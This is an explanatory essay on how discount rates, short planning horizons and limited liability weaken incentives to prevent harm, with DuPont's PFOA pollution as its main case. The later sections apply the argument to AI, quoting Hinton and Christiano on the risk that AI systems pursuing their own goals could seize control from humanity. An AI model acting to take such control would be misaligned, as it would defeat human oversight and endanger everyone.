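# Planning horizons and the risks of powerful technology: do short-term actors pose different dangers from long-term ones?

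## What a planning horizon is, and what is claimed about short-term actors

A planning horizon is how far ahead an actor considers the consequences of its decisions. The actor may be a person, company, investment fund or government, and the horizon may be a financial quarter or a century. (AI researchers use "time horizon" differently, to mean the length of task a system can complete.) Many critics of industry argue that companies and investors with short horizons handle dangerous technology worse than owners with long ones, because a hazardous product tends to bring profit early and harm late.

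Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told Fortune in August 2025 that in AI research, "for the owners of the companies, what's driving the research is short-term profits" (Rogelberg, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, 2025). He said researchers instead follow their curiosity from one small problem to the next, such as how to make a computer recognize things in images, and do not start by asking what will become of humanity. Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humans once it far exceeds human intelligence.

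The statement is hard to test because "short-term" can mean several things. Three months later, in remarks that Fortune also carried, Hinton spoke of the roughly trillion dollars that the same companies are putting into data centers and chips. Owners who spend that much before most of the income exists are planning beyond the next quarter. Even a ten-year plan, which is long for an investor, may be too short for this kind of danger. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes a podcast interview in which he made a different complaint, that the law obliges companies to seek profits for shareholders but does not oblige them to avoid wiping out human beings. That complaint would apply just as well to a company that planned a hundred years ahead.

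### Discount rates and present value

Few actors have a fixed date beyond which they stop looking. Their interest in the future fades, and economists describe the fading with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an actor marks down a future gain or loss. Someone who does not mind whether they get $100 today or $105 in a year has a discount rate of 5%, in an example from the Cato Institute. The present value of a future sum is what it is worth today after the markdown. For a sum F that arrives in t years, at a discount rate r:

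present value = F / (1 + r)^t

The law professors Greenfield and Partnoy (2025), in *The Externality of Discounted Externalities*, work this out for a loss of $10 million due in ten years. At a discount rate of 1%, its present value is about $9.05 million; at 7%, it is about $5.08 million. Those figures are the most that an actor using each rate would rationally pay now to prevent the loss. If prevention costs $6 million, two actors who both calculate correctly will therefore choose differently. The one using 1% will pay for prevention, while the one using 7% does better to invest the $6 million, pay the $10 million when it falls due and keep what is left over.

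A discount rate implies a rough planning horizon. At 7%, a dollar of loss counts for less than ten cents today if it is more than about 34 years away. At 30%, a rate that Greenfield and Partnoy attribute to some start-ups, the loss falls below ten cents in less than nine years.

### Four things that look like short-sightedness

An actor who turns down the $6 million precaution may have any of several reasons, and an outsider sees the same refusal each time.

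One reason to care less about the future is impatience in the strict sense, which philosophers and economists call pure time preference. The encyclopedia article *Time Preference* defines it as discounting future goods "just because they are future". Most discounting has other sources. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses "time discounting" for every reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt that it will ever happen. The paper quotes the Scottish economist John Rae, who observed in 1834 that sailors and soldiers are prodigal with money, and that inhabitants of the West Indies, where the climate was deadly, spent freely there but lived economically once they moved to a healthy part of Europe. The sailors did not need to be impatient to spend freely, since they had good reason to think they might die before they could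 use their savings. In 1937 Paul Samuelson combined all such motives into one number, the discount rate, and economists have mostly used it that way since, although Samuelson himself called the assumption behind his model "completely arbitrary".

Companies' discount rates start from the cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders expect for funding them, rather than from impatience. Many firms then set a higher hurdle rate, the minimum yearly return they demand of a project. Wood (2026) notes that hurdle rates often sit far above the cost of capital, citing data that the economists Niels Gormsen and Kilian Huber gathered from the investor calls of about 1,300 companies in fifteen developed countries. However, most organizations in the survey behind AFP's *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital* (2026) use the cost of capital itself as their baseline,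 and others add a margin for uncertainty. The explanations for high hurdle rates have little to do with disregard for the future. The Reserve Bank of Australia, in *Why Are Investment Hurdle Rates So Sticky?*, suggests that managers avoid lowering the rate for fear of regretting it, and that some assume a long fall in interest rates is temporary. Even so, a high hurdle rate can have the same effect on safety as impatience. A company with a 15% hurdle rate would reject a hypothetical upgrade that saves 9% of its cost each year in avoided accidents, however much its managers care about the future.

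A third reason is that the person deciding will be gone before the harm appears. An executive may expect to retire before anyone discovers a leak, and an investment fund may have an exit date, by which it expects to sell its stake. This differs from a high discount rate because the cut-off is sharp. A fund that plans to sell in year five counts a loss in year four in full and ignores one in year six. An exit date only has this effect if the loss stays hidden until after the sale. If buyers can see it coming, they will pay less for the company, and the seller bears the loss after all.

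Finally, the actor's decision may harm other people instead of the actor. Economists call this an externality, and the harm can come tomorrow or in fifty years.

### When the company pays, and who pays

People who complain about short-term business usually mean this last case as well as the others. Mark Roe of Harvard Law School objects to grouping them together in *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022). He accepts that some companies sacrifice their own future by dropping good investments or cutting research to please the stock market. He calls this short-termism, and Wiersema, Koo and colleagues similarly define it in *Corporate Short-Termism* (2025) as a managerial preference for the short term that undermines the firm's own long-term interests. But he thinks pollution, reckless banking and climate change are mostly a different problem. His article for general readers, *Is Stock-Market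 Short-Termism Really Behind Climate Change?* (Project Syndicate), distinguishes the question of when the corporation pays from the question of who pays.

Roe's test compares a company's early profit with its own later costs, at present value. Let g be the gain today from a risky act, c the cost the company will bear t years later, and h the cost to everyone else at that time.

- If the company goes ahead although g is less than c / (1 + r)^t, it has made itself poorer. This is short-termism.
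- If g is more than c / (1 + r)^t but less than (c + h) / (1 + r)^t, the act pays for the company and costs more in total than it brings in. This is an externality, and an owner who looked carefully at every later year would still approve of it.

Roe's example of a company harming itself is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its executives falsified results to look good each quarter, hoping that later profits would cover the gap. The profits never came, and the fraud badly damaged the company. Roe concedes in a footnote that the example is somewhat awkward, because the executives may have been hiding losses from businesses that were already failing. In that case, pressure from the stock market did not start the trouble.

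DuPont is a better example of a long-term actor causing harm. For six decades, the chemical company discharged a highly toxic substance while making Teflon. It knew that the substance was dangerous and that the human body could not get rid of it, but refused inexpensive measures to reduce the discharge. Judges and commentators praised DuPont throughout this period for its long-term outlook. Someone who held its shares for all sixty years made money from the pollution, even after the company was caught.

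Scandals can make short-termism seem more common than it is. Roe imagines 1,000 firms that each gain $1 million at the expense of outsiders. One gets caught and pays $50 million. Each firm faced only a one-in-a-thousand chance of the penalty, so its expected cost was $50,000 against a gain of $1 million, and together the firms come out $950 million ahead. Longer horizons would not have stopped them, even though the firm that was caught, viewed alone, seems to have traded its future for a quick profit.

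This is why a cure for one problem may leave the other untouched. Taxes on share trading, or rules that shield executives from shareholders, might make a company take c more seriously, but they do nothing about h. A carbon tax, stricter liability or better detection moves some of h into c, which gives the company a reason to care. (Limited liability, which caps owners' losses at the amount they invested, is one reason c falls short in the first place.) But these measures can fail when executives have short horizons, since a fine that lands in year ten will not trouble an executive who leaves in year five. For that case, Roe proposes paying executives in shares they must keep for a long time, though he says this works only if enforcement is strong enough to make the share price fall when the harm becomes public.

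Greenfield and Partnoy show that the division is less clear than it looks. If the company facing the $10 million loss is certain to pay all of it, so that h is zero, it still declines at 7% to spend $6 million on prevention, while a society that discounts at 1% would want the money spent. They treat this gap between the two rates as an externality in its own right. Roe, who had seen an earlier draft of their argument, replies that companies mark down future liability largely because they may never have to pay it. By then the company may have closed, the cause of an illness may be impossible to prove, or the legal deadline for a lawsuit may have passed. This explains many real cases well, including asbestos, but not the case in which payment is certain, where the amount of safety the company buys depends only on the discount rate. The two sides disagree less about remedies, since both want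 governments to change what companies pay or receive, and Roe thinks it would be a mistake to make companies use the public's discount rate for their ordinary business.

### The tragedy of the horizon

Perhaps the most influential statement of the worry is Mark Carney's *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon* (2015), a speech he gave to insurers at Lloyd's of London as governor of the Bank of England. Carney contrasted climate change with the "tragedy of the commons", in which users ruin a shared pasture because each bears only a small part of the damage. He called climate change a tragedy of the horizon because its worst effects would come after the business cycle, the political cycle, and the period that central banks consider, which he put at two to three years for monetary policy and about a decade for financial stability.

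The sentence that introduces these horizons also includes the claim that the harm imposes a cost on future generations which the present one has no direct incentive to fix. That is an externality, so the diagnosis combines two problems, short horizons and externalities. Carney (2019) repeated it almost word for word in *A New Horizon*, but his remedies separate the problems better. To address the short horizon, companies would disclose their emissions and plans, and stress tests would show investors losses beyond the period they usually consider. Carney also proposed that governments publish a range for future carbon prices, rising until the price fully offsets the externality. Looking fifty years ahead would show a central bank the danger to banks and insurers, but it would not make an oil company pay for flood damage to other people.

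### Who gets which label

Listed companies, venture capital and buyout funds, and elected politicians are usually called short-term actors. Shareholders can sell a listed company's stock on any trading day, and *The short-termism trap* (Dow, Han and Sangiorgi, 2024) describes pressure from investors with short horizons as pushing managers toward immediate gains. Venture funds back young companies and buyout funds acquire established ones, both planning to sell. Politicians face the next election. Families, foundations, sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) and states themselves are called long-term, mainly because nothing forces them to sell by a given date.

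These labels are guesses about behavior and need testing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Limits of Aligning Corporate Law With Environmental and Sustainability Regulation* (2025) contrasts private investors with governments, which it says have longer horizons and much lower discount rates. Yet Greenfield and Partnoy report that the US Office of Management and Budget sets a base rate of 7% for federal investments and regulation, the same figure they use as a cautious estimate for a company. Listed companies also have some very patient owners. Index funds, which hold shares in every company in a stock index and hardly ever sell, own about a fifth of the US stock market by Roe's count. He also finds the evidence mixed on whether share prices make companies short-sighted. Venture capital, with discount rates of 30% to 70%, seems the safest to call short-term, but part of such a rate reflects the chance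 that a start-up will fail, so its backers, like Rae's sailors, discount the future partly because it is uncertain.

Whatever its source, a planning horizon affects danger only through the decisions it changes. It can affect what gets built, because a developer with three years of funding has little use for a project that pays off in fifteen. It affects how much an actor spends on safety, since precautions cost money now to guard against later losses. It also affects when a technology is released, since waiting may allow more testing but delays income. And it may determine whether rivals hold back together, because a developer has reason to keep a promise of restraint only if it values future cooperation more than the gain from breaking the promise today. A longer horizon does not necessarily make every one of these choices safer, because an owner who expects to hold a technology for decades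 also has decades of profit to gain from developing it first.

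## How discounting shrinks a harm that arrives decades later

Suppose a company will certainly have to pay $1 billion for something it does today. How much it would rationally spend now to prevent that loss depends on its discount rate and on when the bill arrives. The present-value formula gives these amounts:

| Discount rate | Loss 3 years away | Loss 10 years away | Loss 30 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
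| 3% | $915 million | $744 million | $412 million |
| 7% | $816 million | $508 million | $131 million |
| 15% | $658 million | $247 million | $15 million |

To prevent a $1 billion loss thirty years away, a company that discounts at 3% would pay up to $412 million, while one that discounts at 15% would pay up to $15 million, so they would disagree about any precaution priced between those amounts. If the loss were three years away, the limits would be $915 million and $658 million. The patient company values a loss t years away (1.15/1.03)^t times as highly as the impatient one does, which is about 1.4 times at three years and 27 times at thirty.

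A company that gives a distant loss little weight can invest what it saves and pay for the loss later, as in the earlier $10 million example. This works only if the company actually sets the money aside and if money can make up for the harm.

Most companies quote nominal discount rates, which include expected inflation. A nominal rate suits a bill fixed in dollars, but if the bill will rise with prices, as medical costs do, the company should use a real rate, which excludes inflation. With 3% inflation, a nominal rate of 7% is a real rate of about 3.9%, and using the real rate raises the present value of the thirty-year loss from $131 million to about $319 million.

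### The rates that companies use

American companies were already using high rates in 1990. That autumn, when many Americans feared that their manufacturers were losing to more patient Japanese rivals, Poterba and Summers surveyed the chief executives of the Fortune 1,000, a list of the largest US companies. *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies’ Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (1995) reports 228 usable replies and an average hurdle rate of 12.2% after inflation. Since the mid-1920s, shareholders had earned about 7% a year after inflation and corporate bondholders less than 2%.

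The response rate was low, and executives who worried about short-sightedness may have been more likely to reply. Even so, the replies did not suggest that horizons had shrunk during the 1980s. On average, the executives said 21.1% of their research budget went to projects with no expected payoff within five years, up from 18.6% ten years earlier.

Poterba and Summers also noticed that companies can become short-sighted by accident. People who propose projects tend to exaggerate the returns, and some senior managers respond by raising the hurdle rate instead of cutting the forecasts. If the forecasts are 10% too high, the right correction is to cut them by about 9%. Raising the rate from 8% to 11% cuts the value of a gain three years away by 8%, which is about right, but cuts the value of a gain thirty years away by 56%. The higher rate would reduce the value of a precaution against a distant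 accident just as much, even if nobody had exaggerated its benefits.

A one-time survey cannot show how a company's rate changes, so Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, followed listed companies over time through their quarterly conference calls with analysts and investors. Managers sometimes mention their hurdle rate on these calls, and they have reason to be accurate because analysts can compare the number with later results and lawyers can use the calls as evidence. Gormsen and Huber searched about 400,000 transcripts from 2002 to 2021 for relevant terms. Research assistants then read 74,000 paragraphs over about two and a half years, with at least two people checking each paragraph.

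The researchers counted a rate only when a manager stated it as a required minimum. In early 2014, for example, the software company Intuit told analysts on a call that its cost of capital was about 9% or 9.5% and its hurdle rate was 15%, so the researchers recorded 9.25% and 15%. Intuit had said earlier in the call that it invested in opportunities yielding at least 15%, but that remark alone would have been too vague to include. The search produced 2,728 discount rates from 1,284 companies, most of them large.

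Companies' hurdle rates averaged 15.7%, while their estimates of their cost of capital averaged 8.4%. Much of this difference arises because many companies leave headquarters costs out of their project forecasts and raise the hurdle rate to compensate. Among companies that Gormsen and Huber could be sure had counted all their overhead, the average rate was 11.5%, about 3 percentage points above the cost of capital.

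A difference of about three percentage points in the discount rate is enough to matter for a harm that arrives decades later. A $1 billion loss thirty years away has a present value of $89 million at a rate of 8.4% and $38 million at 11.5%. If the loss is three years away, the same increase lowers its present value only from $785 million to $721 million.

In the United States, the gap between companies' discount rates and their cost of capital widened from 3 percentage points in 2002 to 5 in 2020, according to Gormsen and Huber's *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025). It grew largely because capital became cheaper and companies did not lower their discount rates to match. Most companies change their discount rate less than once every five years. When two observations of a company's discount rate were up to two years apart, they differed in only 17% of cases, and when they were three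 or four years apart, they differed in a third. Yet about 70% of companies revised their estimate of the cost of capital within two years, so managers knew that it had changed. In 2014, the finance chief of the pipeline company Spectra Energy told analysts that it had not lowered its hurdle rates by as much as long-term interest rates had fallen.

Investors were accepting lower returns over these two decades, but managers kept requiring the same return from new projects. This fits poorly with the idea that impatient investors force short horizons on companies. On the calls, many managers defended stable rates as a protection for shareholders, saying that a high required return stops executives from expanding the company for their own glory. Gormsen and Huber found that the gap between the return managers required and the return investors accepted widened at companies with strong market power,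 but hardly changed at those with little. A company in a competitive market cannot turn down good projects for long without losing business to rivals.

A one-point rise in a company's discount rate lowers its investment rate by about 0.8 points the following year. But companies use these rates to judge new projects, and neither study tested whether they also apply them to future accidents or lawsuits. Most of the companies that Poterba and Summers surveyed had several hurdle rates, with an average gap of 11.2 points between the lowest and highest, and the few executives who explained the difference said that strategic projects got the low rates. A company could give safety a low rate too. Standard finance theory also supports a lower rate for a legal penalty than for a risky investment, as long as the size of the penalty does not rise and fall with the economy.

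### DuPont's choice in 1984

A long delay can weaken a penalty even at that lower rate. The clearest evidence comes from DuPont, Roe's example of a long-term owner causing harm. Lawsuits made thousands of the company's internal documents public, and Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used them to reconstruct one decision with the numbers its executives had at the time.

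DuPont discharged a toxic chemical called PFOA from its Teflon plant in West Virginia. By the early 1960s, the company's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978, the company's doctor noted raised liver enzymes in workers' blood. By the end of the 1970s, DuPont knew that PFOA does not break down in the environment and builds up in the human body.

In 1981, 3M, which supplied DuPont with PFOA, reported that the chemical caused birth defects in rats. DuPont then monitored seven pregnant workers, and two of the babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils. The company moved women out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbors. In 1984, employees quietly collected tap water from their homes and from public fountains around the plant, and tests found PFOA in it.

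In May of that year, the heads of nine business units met the chief toxicologist and members of the legal and scientific staff. They had three options:

- stop using PFOA;
- keep using it and install equipment to reduce the emissions;
- keep using it and change nothing.

The executives understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. They chose to change nothing, and the company later more than doubled its production of PFOA.

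The middle option, an incinerator, was cheap. According to a memo on the meeting, it would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Using a real discount rate of 5.6%, Shapira and Zingales calculate a present value of $18.8 million if the incinerator ran forever. If DuPont had shut it down in 2013, when the company gave up PFOA, the figure would have been about $15 million.

Stopping altogether would have been far more expensive. DuPont's managers thought this would put $100 million to $200 million of annual profit at risk. The two scholars value that profit at about $1.1 billion in 1984.

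By comparison, they put the damage to the neighbors at $369 million or more. Their estimate covers 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and six diseases that an independent science panel later linked to PFOA. It counts medical bills and deaths, always using the low end of the panel's ranges, and leaves out environmental harm and years lived in poor health. Spending $19 million would clearly have been better for society, since it would have prevented much of this damage and kept the profits.

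For DuPont's shareholders, the relevant figure was the penalty, which eventually came to about $1.14 billion. The company paid about $474 million of this in 2005 for a drinking-water settlement, a health study with medical monitoring, and a federal fine. It paid the other $670 million in 2017, 33 years after the meeting, to settle about 3,500 lawsuits. Shapira and Zingales discount these sums to 1984 at 9.8%, the rate on short-term US government debt that year, and arrive at about $100 million.

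They sum this up by saying that $1 billion in 2017 was equivalent to $100 million in 1984. Taken literally, that implies a discount rate of 7.2% a year. This is lower than 9.8% because it treats everything as a single payment in 2017, while the money due in 2005 makes up about two-thirds of the present value. Discounted at 9.8%, a single payment of $1 billion in 2017 would have had a present value of $46 million in 1984.

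The incinerator was therefore worth buying only if the chance of getting caught, p, was high enough:

p × $100 million > $18.8 million, so p > 19%

If DuPont's executives thought the chance of being caught was below 19%, polluting was the better choice for shareholders, even if the executives knew exactly what the company would have to pay.

Part of the drop from $1.14 billion to $100 million reflects inflation rather than the delay itself, because a 2017 dollar buys less than a 1984 dollar. American households in 1984 expected prices to rise by 4.2% a year, and at that rate the payments come to about $370 million in 1984 money. If DuPont had faced that bill immediately, the incinerator would have been worth buying at any chance of detection above about 5%. So if the executives put the chance somewhere between 5% and 19%, the delay alone made the incinerator not worth buying. If they thought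 DuPont was sure to be caught, even the discounted penalty would have justified the incinerator, though not giving up Teflon's profits.

Nobody knows how likely they thought they were to be caught. Shapira and Zingales argue that they must have thought it unlikely, and their better evidence comes from the whole industry. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency let chemical companies report known risks late without facing full penalties. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined, which suggests that companies had usually gotten away with hiding risks.

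They also point to four lucky breaks for the plaintiffs:

- Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, took the case.
- DuPont's own lawyers had written frankly in emails that they did not expect anyone to read.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxic substance to claim the cost of medical checks before they fell ill.
- Bilott's team spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which made the later lawsuits possible.

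If each of these had a 50% chance, the chance of all four happening was about 6%. That calculation is less convincing because it covers only the way DuPont got caught, and there may have been others.

The discount rate in this case was not unusual. The US government, the safest borrower, paid 9.8% on its short-term debt that year. Its ten-year debt paid 13.5% in the week of the meeting. At that rate, the present value of the penalties would have been only about $43 million and that of the incinerator about $12 million, which raises the threshold to 27%. DuPont was also widely admired for thinking ahead. In a 2017 summary of the research, Shapira and Zingales considered whether the decision was myopic and concluded that a manager who cared only about shareholder value would have made the same one. Someone who considered the consequences in every year up to 2017 could still have rejected the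 incinerator.

In Roe's terms, the law eventually turned harm to outsiders into a cost to the company, but discounting over the long delay removed most of that cost's present value. A longer planning horizon would not have helped much without a lower discount rate or a higher chance of getting caught.

This is a single case, and Shapira and Zingales make no claim about how common such decisions are. They chose DuPont because a company with its reputation seemed among the least likely to make one. Their calculation shows that polluting could pay, not that the executives chose it for that reason. The memo on the 1984 meeting left out key facts about the chemical, but it recorded a consensus that PFOA was not a health hazard at low, long-term exposure, so some of those present may have believed that the neighbors were safe. The article also quotes DuPont insiders calling PFOA the company's "number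 one legal issue", but it dates the phrase to the 1980s in one passage and to the early 1990s in another, so the quote is weak evidence of what anyone expected in May 1984.

### Shortening the delay

Shapira and Zingales doubt that raising the fines would work, because a larger fine gives a company more reason to hide what it knows. DuPont already had a lawyer giving workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

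Such tactics lower a company's chance of getting caught and delay payment if it is caught. At a 7% discount rate, delaying a $670 million settlement by one year saves the company about $44 million in present value.

The two scholars would rather make the penalty arrive sooner. They calculate that if all of DuPont's payments had come ten years earlier, their present value in 1984 would have been $255 million, and polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of getting caught was below 7.4%. If the payments had come twenty years earlier, the present value would have been roughly $650 million at the same discount rate (the article gives $746 million), and the threshold about 3%.

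For about half a century, hardly anyone outside the industry knew about DuPont's pollution. After the facts began to come out in the early 2000s, the company took roughly sixteen more years to pay most of the money. Some of that time went on ordinary legal process, and some on DuPont's motions, appeals and requests to wait for its own investigations.

For the second part, Shapira and Zingales propose a wider use of prejudgment interest, which a court adds to an award for the time between the harm and the judgment. If a court adds interest at a rate i to an award L, and the company discounts at r, the award's present value at the time of the harm is:

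L × ((1 + i) / (1 + r))^t

When i equals r, the fraction is one and the company gains nothing by waiting. American courts rarely award close to that much interest. Many states cap it, and the state law that applied to DuPont required the victims to show that the company had never seriously considered settling, which is almost impossible to prove. Most courts also award simple interest, which does not compound. Over 33 years, simple interest at 9.8% turns an award of $100 million into $423 million, while compound interest turns it into nearly $2.2 billion. For a company that discounts at 9.8%, owing $423 million after 33 years is equivalent to paying only $19 million at the start, so the delay still removes four-fifths of the penalty.

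Shapira and Zingales want judges to award interest more readily, to compound it, and to consider setting it at the company's own cost of borrowing. They suggest that rate because victims who wait for payment bear the risk that the company will lose value. One weakness is that interest runs only from the date a claim arises. If a court counts that date from a diagnosis, no interest accrues for the years between exposure and illness.

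Interest also does nothing about harm that stays secret, so Shapira and Zingales would pay employees who report pollution, as the United States already does for people who expose fraud against the government. Scores of people inside DuPont knew about PFOA, and none went to the regulator. A 3M employee did, and 3M then announced that it would stop making the chemical. Bilott first learned of PFOA from that announcement. Shapira and Zingales guess that a reward of tens of millions of dollars would have persuaded someone at DuPont to speak, which seems likely, though nobody can test it. Neither remedy does much if the company cannot pay when it is held liable.

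### When the danger is three years away

Discounting shrank DuPont's penalties because they were decades away, but some of the people most worried about AI expect a catastrophe much sooner. Paul Christiano helped invent a widely used method of training AI systems on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the first of his Hinton Lectures in November 2026, which Wiblin (2026) published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

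Christiano said that nobody can derive a probability from a model or a comparable past event, and that any figure is someone's opinion. He thought the chance would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, and hoped it was much lower in practice. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) repeats the estimates he gave in September of a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and a 15% chance within three.

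Discounting has little effect over periods this short. A loss three years away keeps 82% of its value at a discount rate of 7% and 66% at 15%. At 30%, the rate that Greenfield and Partnoy attribute to some start-ups, it keeps 46%. Suppose a hypothetical AI company worth $500 billion would lose everything in a takeover, and its owners accept the estimate of a 15% chance that this happens. Their expected loss is $75 billion. Even if all of it falls at the end of the third year, its present value is $69 billion for owners who discount at 3% and $49 billion for owners who discount at 15%. Both groups would gain by spending $40 billion on a measure that removed the danger, even if they cared only about their own investment.

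If such a company spends far less than that, its discount rate is probably not the main reason. The owners may not believe the estimate, or may expect a rival to cause the disaster whatever they do. They may plan to exit before year three. And the harm from a takeover would be far larger than anything the company could lose.

Discounting matters more if the danger is further away. Christiano said that much of the risk lies further in the future, and for an owner who expects a catastrophe in thirty years, discounting shrinks the harm as it did for DuPont. A high discount rate can also raise the risk of an early catastrophe by making it more costly to postpone a release. But an owner who shares Christiano's view of the next three years has reason to want more safety even if they are impatient.

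## Losses that never reach the company: limited liability and harm to others

DuPont at least had the money to pay for the harm it caused. A company that causes a much bigger disaster may not, and because of limited liability, any harm beyond what the company is worth costs its owners no money. This gives a company a reason to spend too little on safety even if its owners look centuries ahead and never discount future losses.

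### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call people judgment-proof when a court can order them to pay but they do not have the money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects their incentive to prevent accidents. Liability gives a person with $30,000 no more reason to prevent an accident that would cost others $100,000 than one that would cost others $30,000, since the person would lose everything either way.

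Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm:

- society's expected loss = 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion
- the company's expected loss = 1% × $10 billion = $100 million

A $1 billion safety measure that halved the risk of a disaster would cut society's expected losses by $5 billion but the company's by only $50 million. A company that cared only about its owners' money would reject the measure whether the possible harm was $100 billion or $10 trillion. This is true even with no discounting and even if the disaster could happen tomorrow.

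A lower discount rate helps a little, because owners who put more value on future profits have more to lose if the company fails. A company that earns $700 million a year forever is worth $10 billion at a discount rate of 7% and about $23 billion at 3%. The more patient owners have an expected loss of about $233 million, which is only about 2% of society's expected loss.

In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that much care, L is the harm, and y is the company's assets, which are less than L. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible. Under strict liability, a company must pay for any accident it causes, but it can lose only y, so it minimizes x + p(x)y instead. As a result, it spends too little on care, and if y is small enough it spends nothing. It may also start projects that it shouldn't. Shavell gives the example of an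 electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

The other main legal rule, negligence, sometimes does better. Under this rule, a company that took proper care owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. Suppose an $80 million measure would halve the risk in the example above, and courts would accept it as proper care. Under strict liability, the measure would cut the company's expected payment by only $50 million, so the company would refuse. Under negligence, it would remove the whole expected payment of $100 million, so the company would buy it. But the company would not spend more than $100 million on safety under either rule, because it could do nothing and risk losing everything, for an expected loss of $100 million.

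### Polluters after a Supreme Court ruling

Governments keep limited liability because it lets people invest in many companies without watching each one. That benefit is weaker when one company owns another, since a parent company can usually supervise its subsidiary. American courts therefore sometimes make parents pay for harm their subsidiaries cause. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) uses a change in this practice to test the theory on industrial pollution.

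Under the Superfund law of 1980, polluters must pay to clean up toxic sites, which costs $43 million on average. For years, federal courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary that had run out of money. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. Others held it liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In 1998, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*, ruling that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

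The ruling gave new protection to parent companies in the first group of regions and changed little in the second. Akey and Appel followed 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, using reports their plants filed with the Environmental Protection Agency. About half the plants were in each group of regions. In their main tests, they compared plants that had the same parent but were in different regions, and plants that used the same chemicals.

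After the ruling, toxic pollution of the ground rose by 5% to 9% at the newly protected plants, relative to the others. Production did not change noticeably, but the plants made at least 15% fewer pollution-reducing improvements to their production processes, such as modifying equipment.

Several checks support the view that limited liability caused the rise. Plants without a parent company, which the ruling should not have affected, did not increase their pollution. Air and water pollution did not clearly change, which fits because Superfund enforcement concentrates on ground pollution. The increase came from subsidiaries that were slower than most to pay their bills. The theory predicts this, because a parent's protection matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay.

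The size of the effect is less certain. Nearly 85% of the observations showed no ground pollution, so Akey and Appel used the logarithm of one plus the number of pounds. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022) warn that regressions of this type can even produce estimates with the wrong sign. Akey and Appel found a similar rise when they looked only at plants that had already been polluting the ground before the ruling, and when they measured ground pollution as a share of all emissions. They also had only eleven court regions to compare, although the effect remained when they left out any one of them.

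The ruling may also have had more effect on companies that already had short horizons. Parent companies that were close to financial distress, or already paying for cleanups, responded most strongly. Akey and Appel suggest that such companies may have put their immediate need for cash ahead of avoiding a later bill.

### Bankers who married at different times

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) examines the personal wealth of the people who ran New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Bank shareholders then often had double liability, so if the bank failed they could lose their investment and have to pay in a similar amount again. A banker's household could therefore lose much more than its shares.

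New marital property laws reduced this danger for some bankers. The laws separated a wife's property from her husband's, so his creditors could not take it. This protection applied only to couples who married after the law took effect, so two bankers in the same state could have different amounts to lose depending on when they had married.

Koudijs and colleagues found that banks whose managers married after such a law borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. These banks also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

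Bankers who married later may have been younger and less experienced, which could also have made their banks riskier, but that would not easily explain why the effect grew with the amount of protection. A more serious problem is that the result is hard to apply to large modern companies, whose managers rarely risk their household's property on the company's debts. The study still helps separate the effects of liability from those of patience, because a wedding date is unlikely to change how far ahead a banker plans.

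Bank owners can keep the profits of risky lending and leave depositors with some of the losses, as *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2019) explains in its summary of the research. Depositors are unusual victims because those who notice the danger can withdraw their money or ask for more interest. People living near a leaking landfill have no similar way to put pressure on the polluter, so the incentive to take risks at their expense may be stronger.

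### When nobody is left to sue

In both studies, courts and creditors survived to collect what they could. Human extinction would leave no plaintiff, no court and no money of any value, so legal liability would add nothing to what the owners lost when the company disappeared.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) tries to estimate how much everyone else would lose from human extinction. He supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time, which would allow at least 10^16 future lives of normal length. On these figures, the roughly eight billion people alive today are fewer than one in a million of those who would benefit from preventing extinction.

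Governments, like companies, have reason to spend too little on reducing the risk of disaster, because much of the benefit goes to people in other countries. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), the Oxford research center that Bostrom led, described reducing this risk as a global public good, meaning that everyone gains from it whoever pays. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if it paid the full cost of a measure that protected everyone, about 96% of the people protected would live elsewhere.

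Bostrom's number depends on counting possible future people as much as living ones, which many philosophers reject. If only living people count, the gap between a company's loss and everyone else's is smaller but still enormous. At $10 million per life, a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of $800 trillion, while the company in the earlier example would still count only $100 million.

One objection to this comparison is that a disaster that kills everyone would kill the company's owners and employees too, and limited liability protects only their savings. Suppose the company has 10,000 owners and employees, and each values their own life at $10 million. Together their lives are worth $100 billion to them, ten times as much as the company. Including their lives raises their expected loss from $100 million to $1.1 billion.

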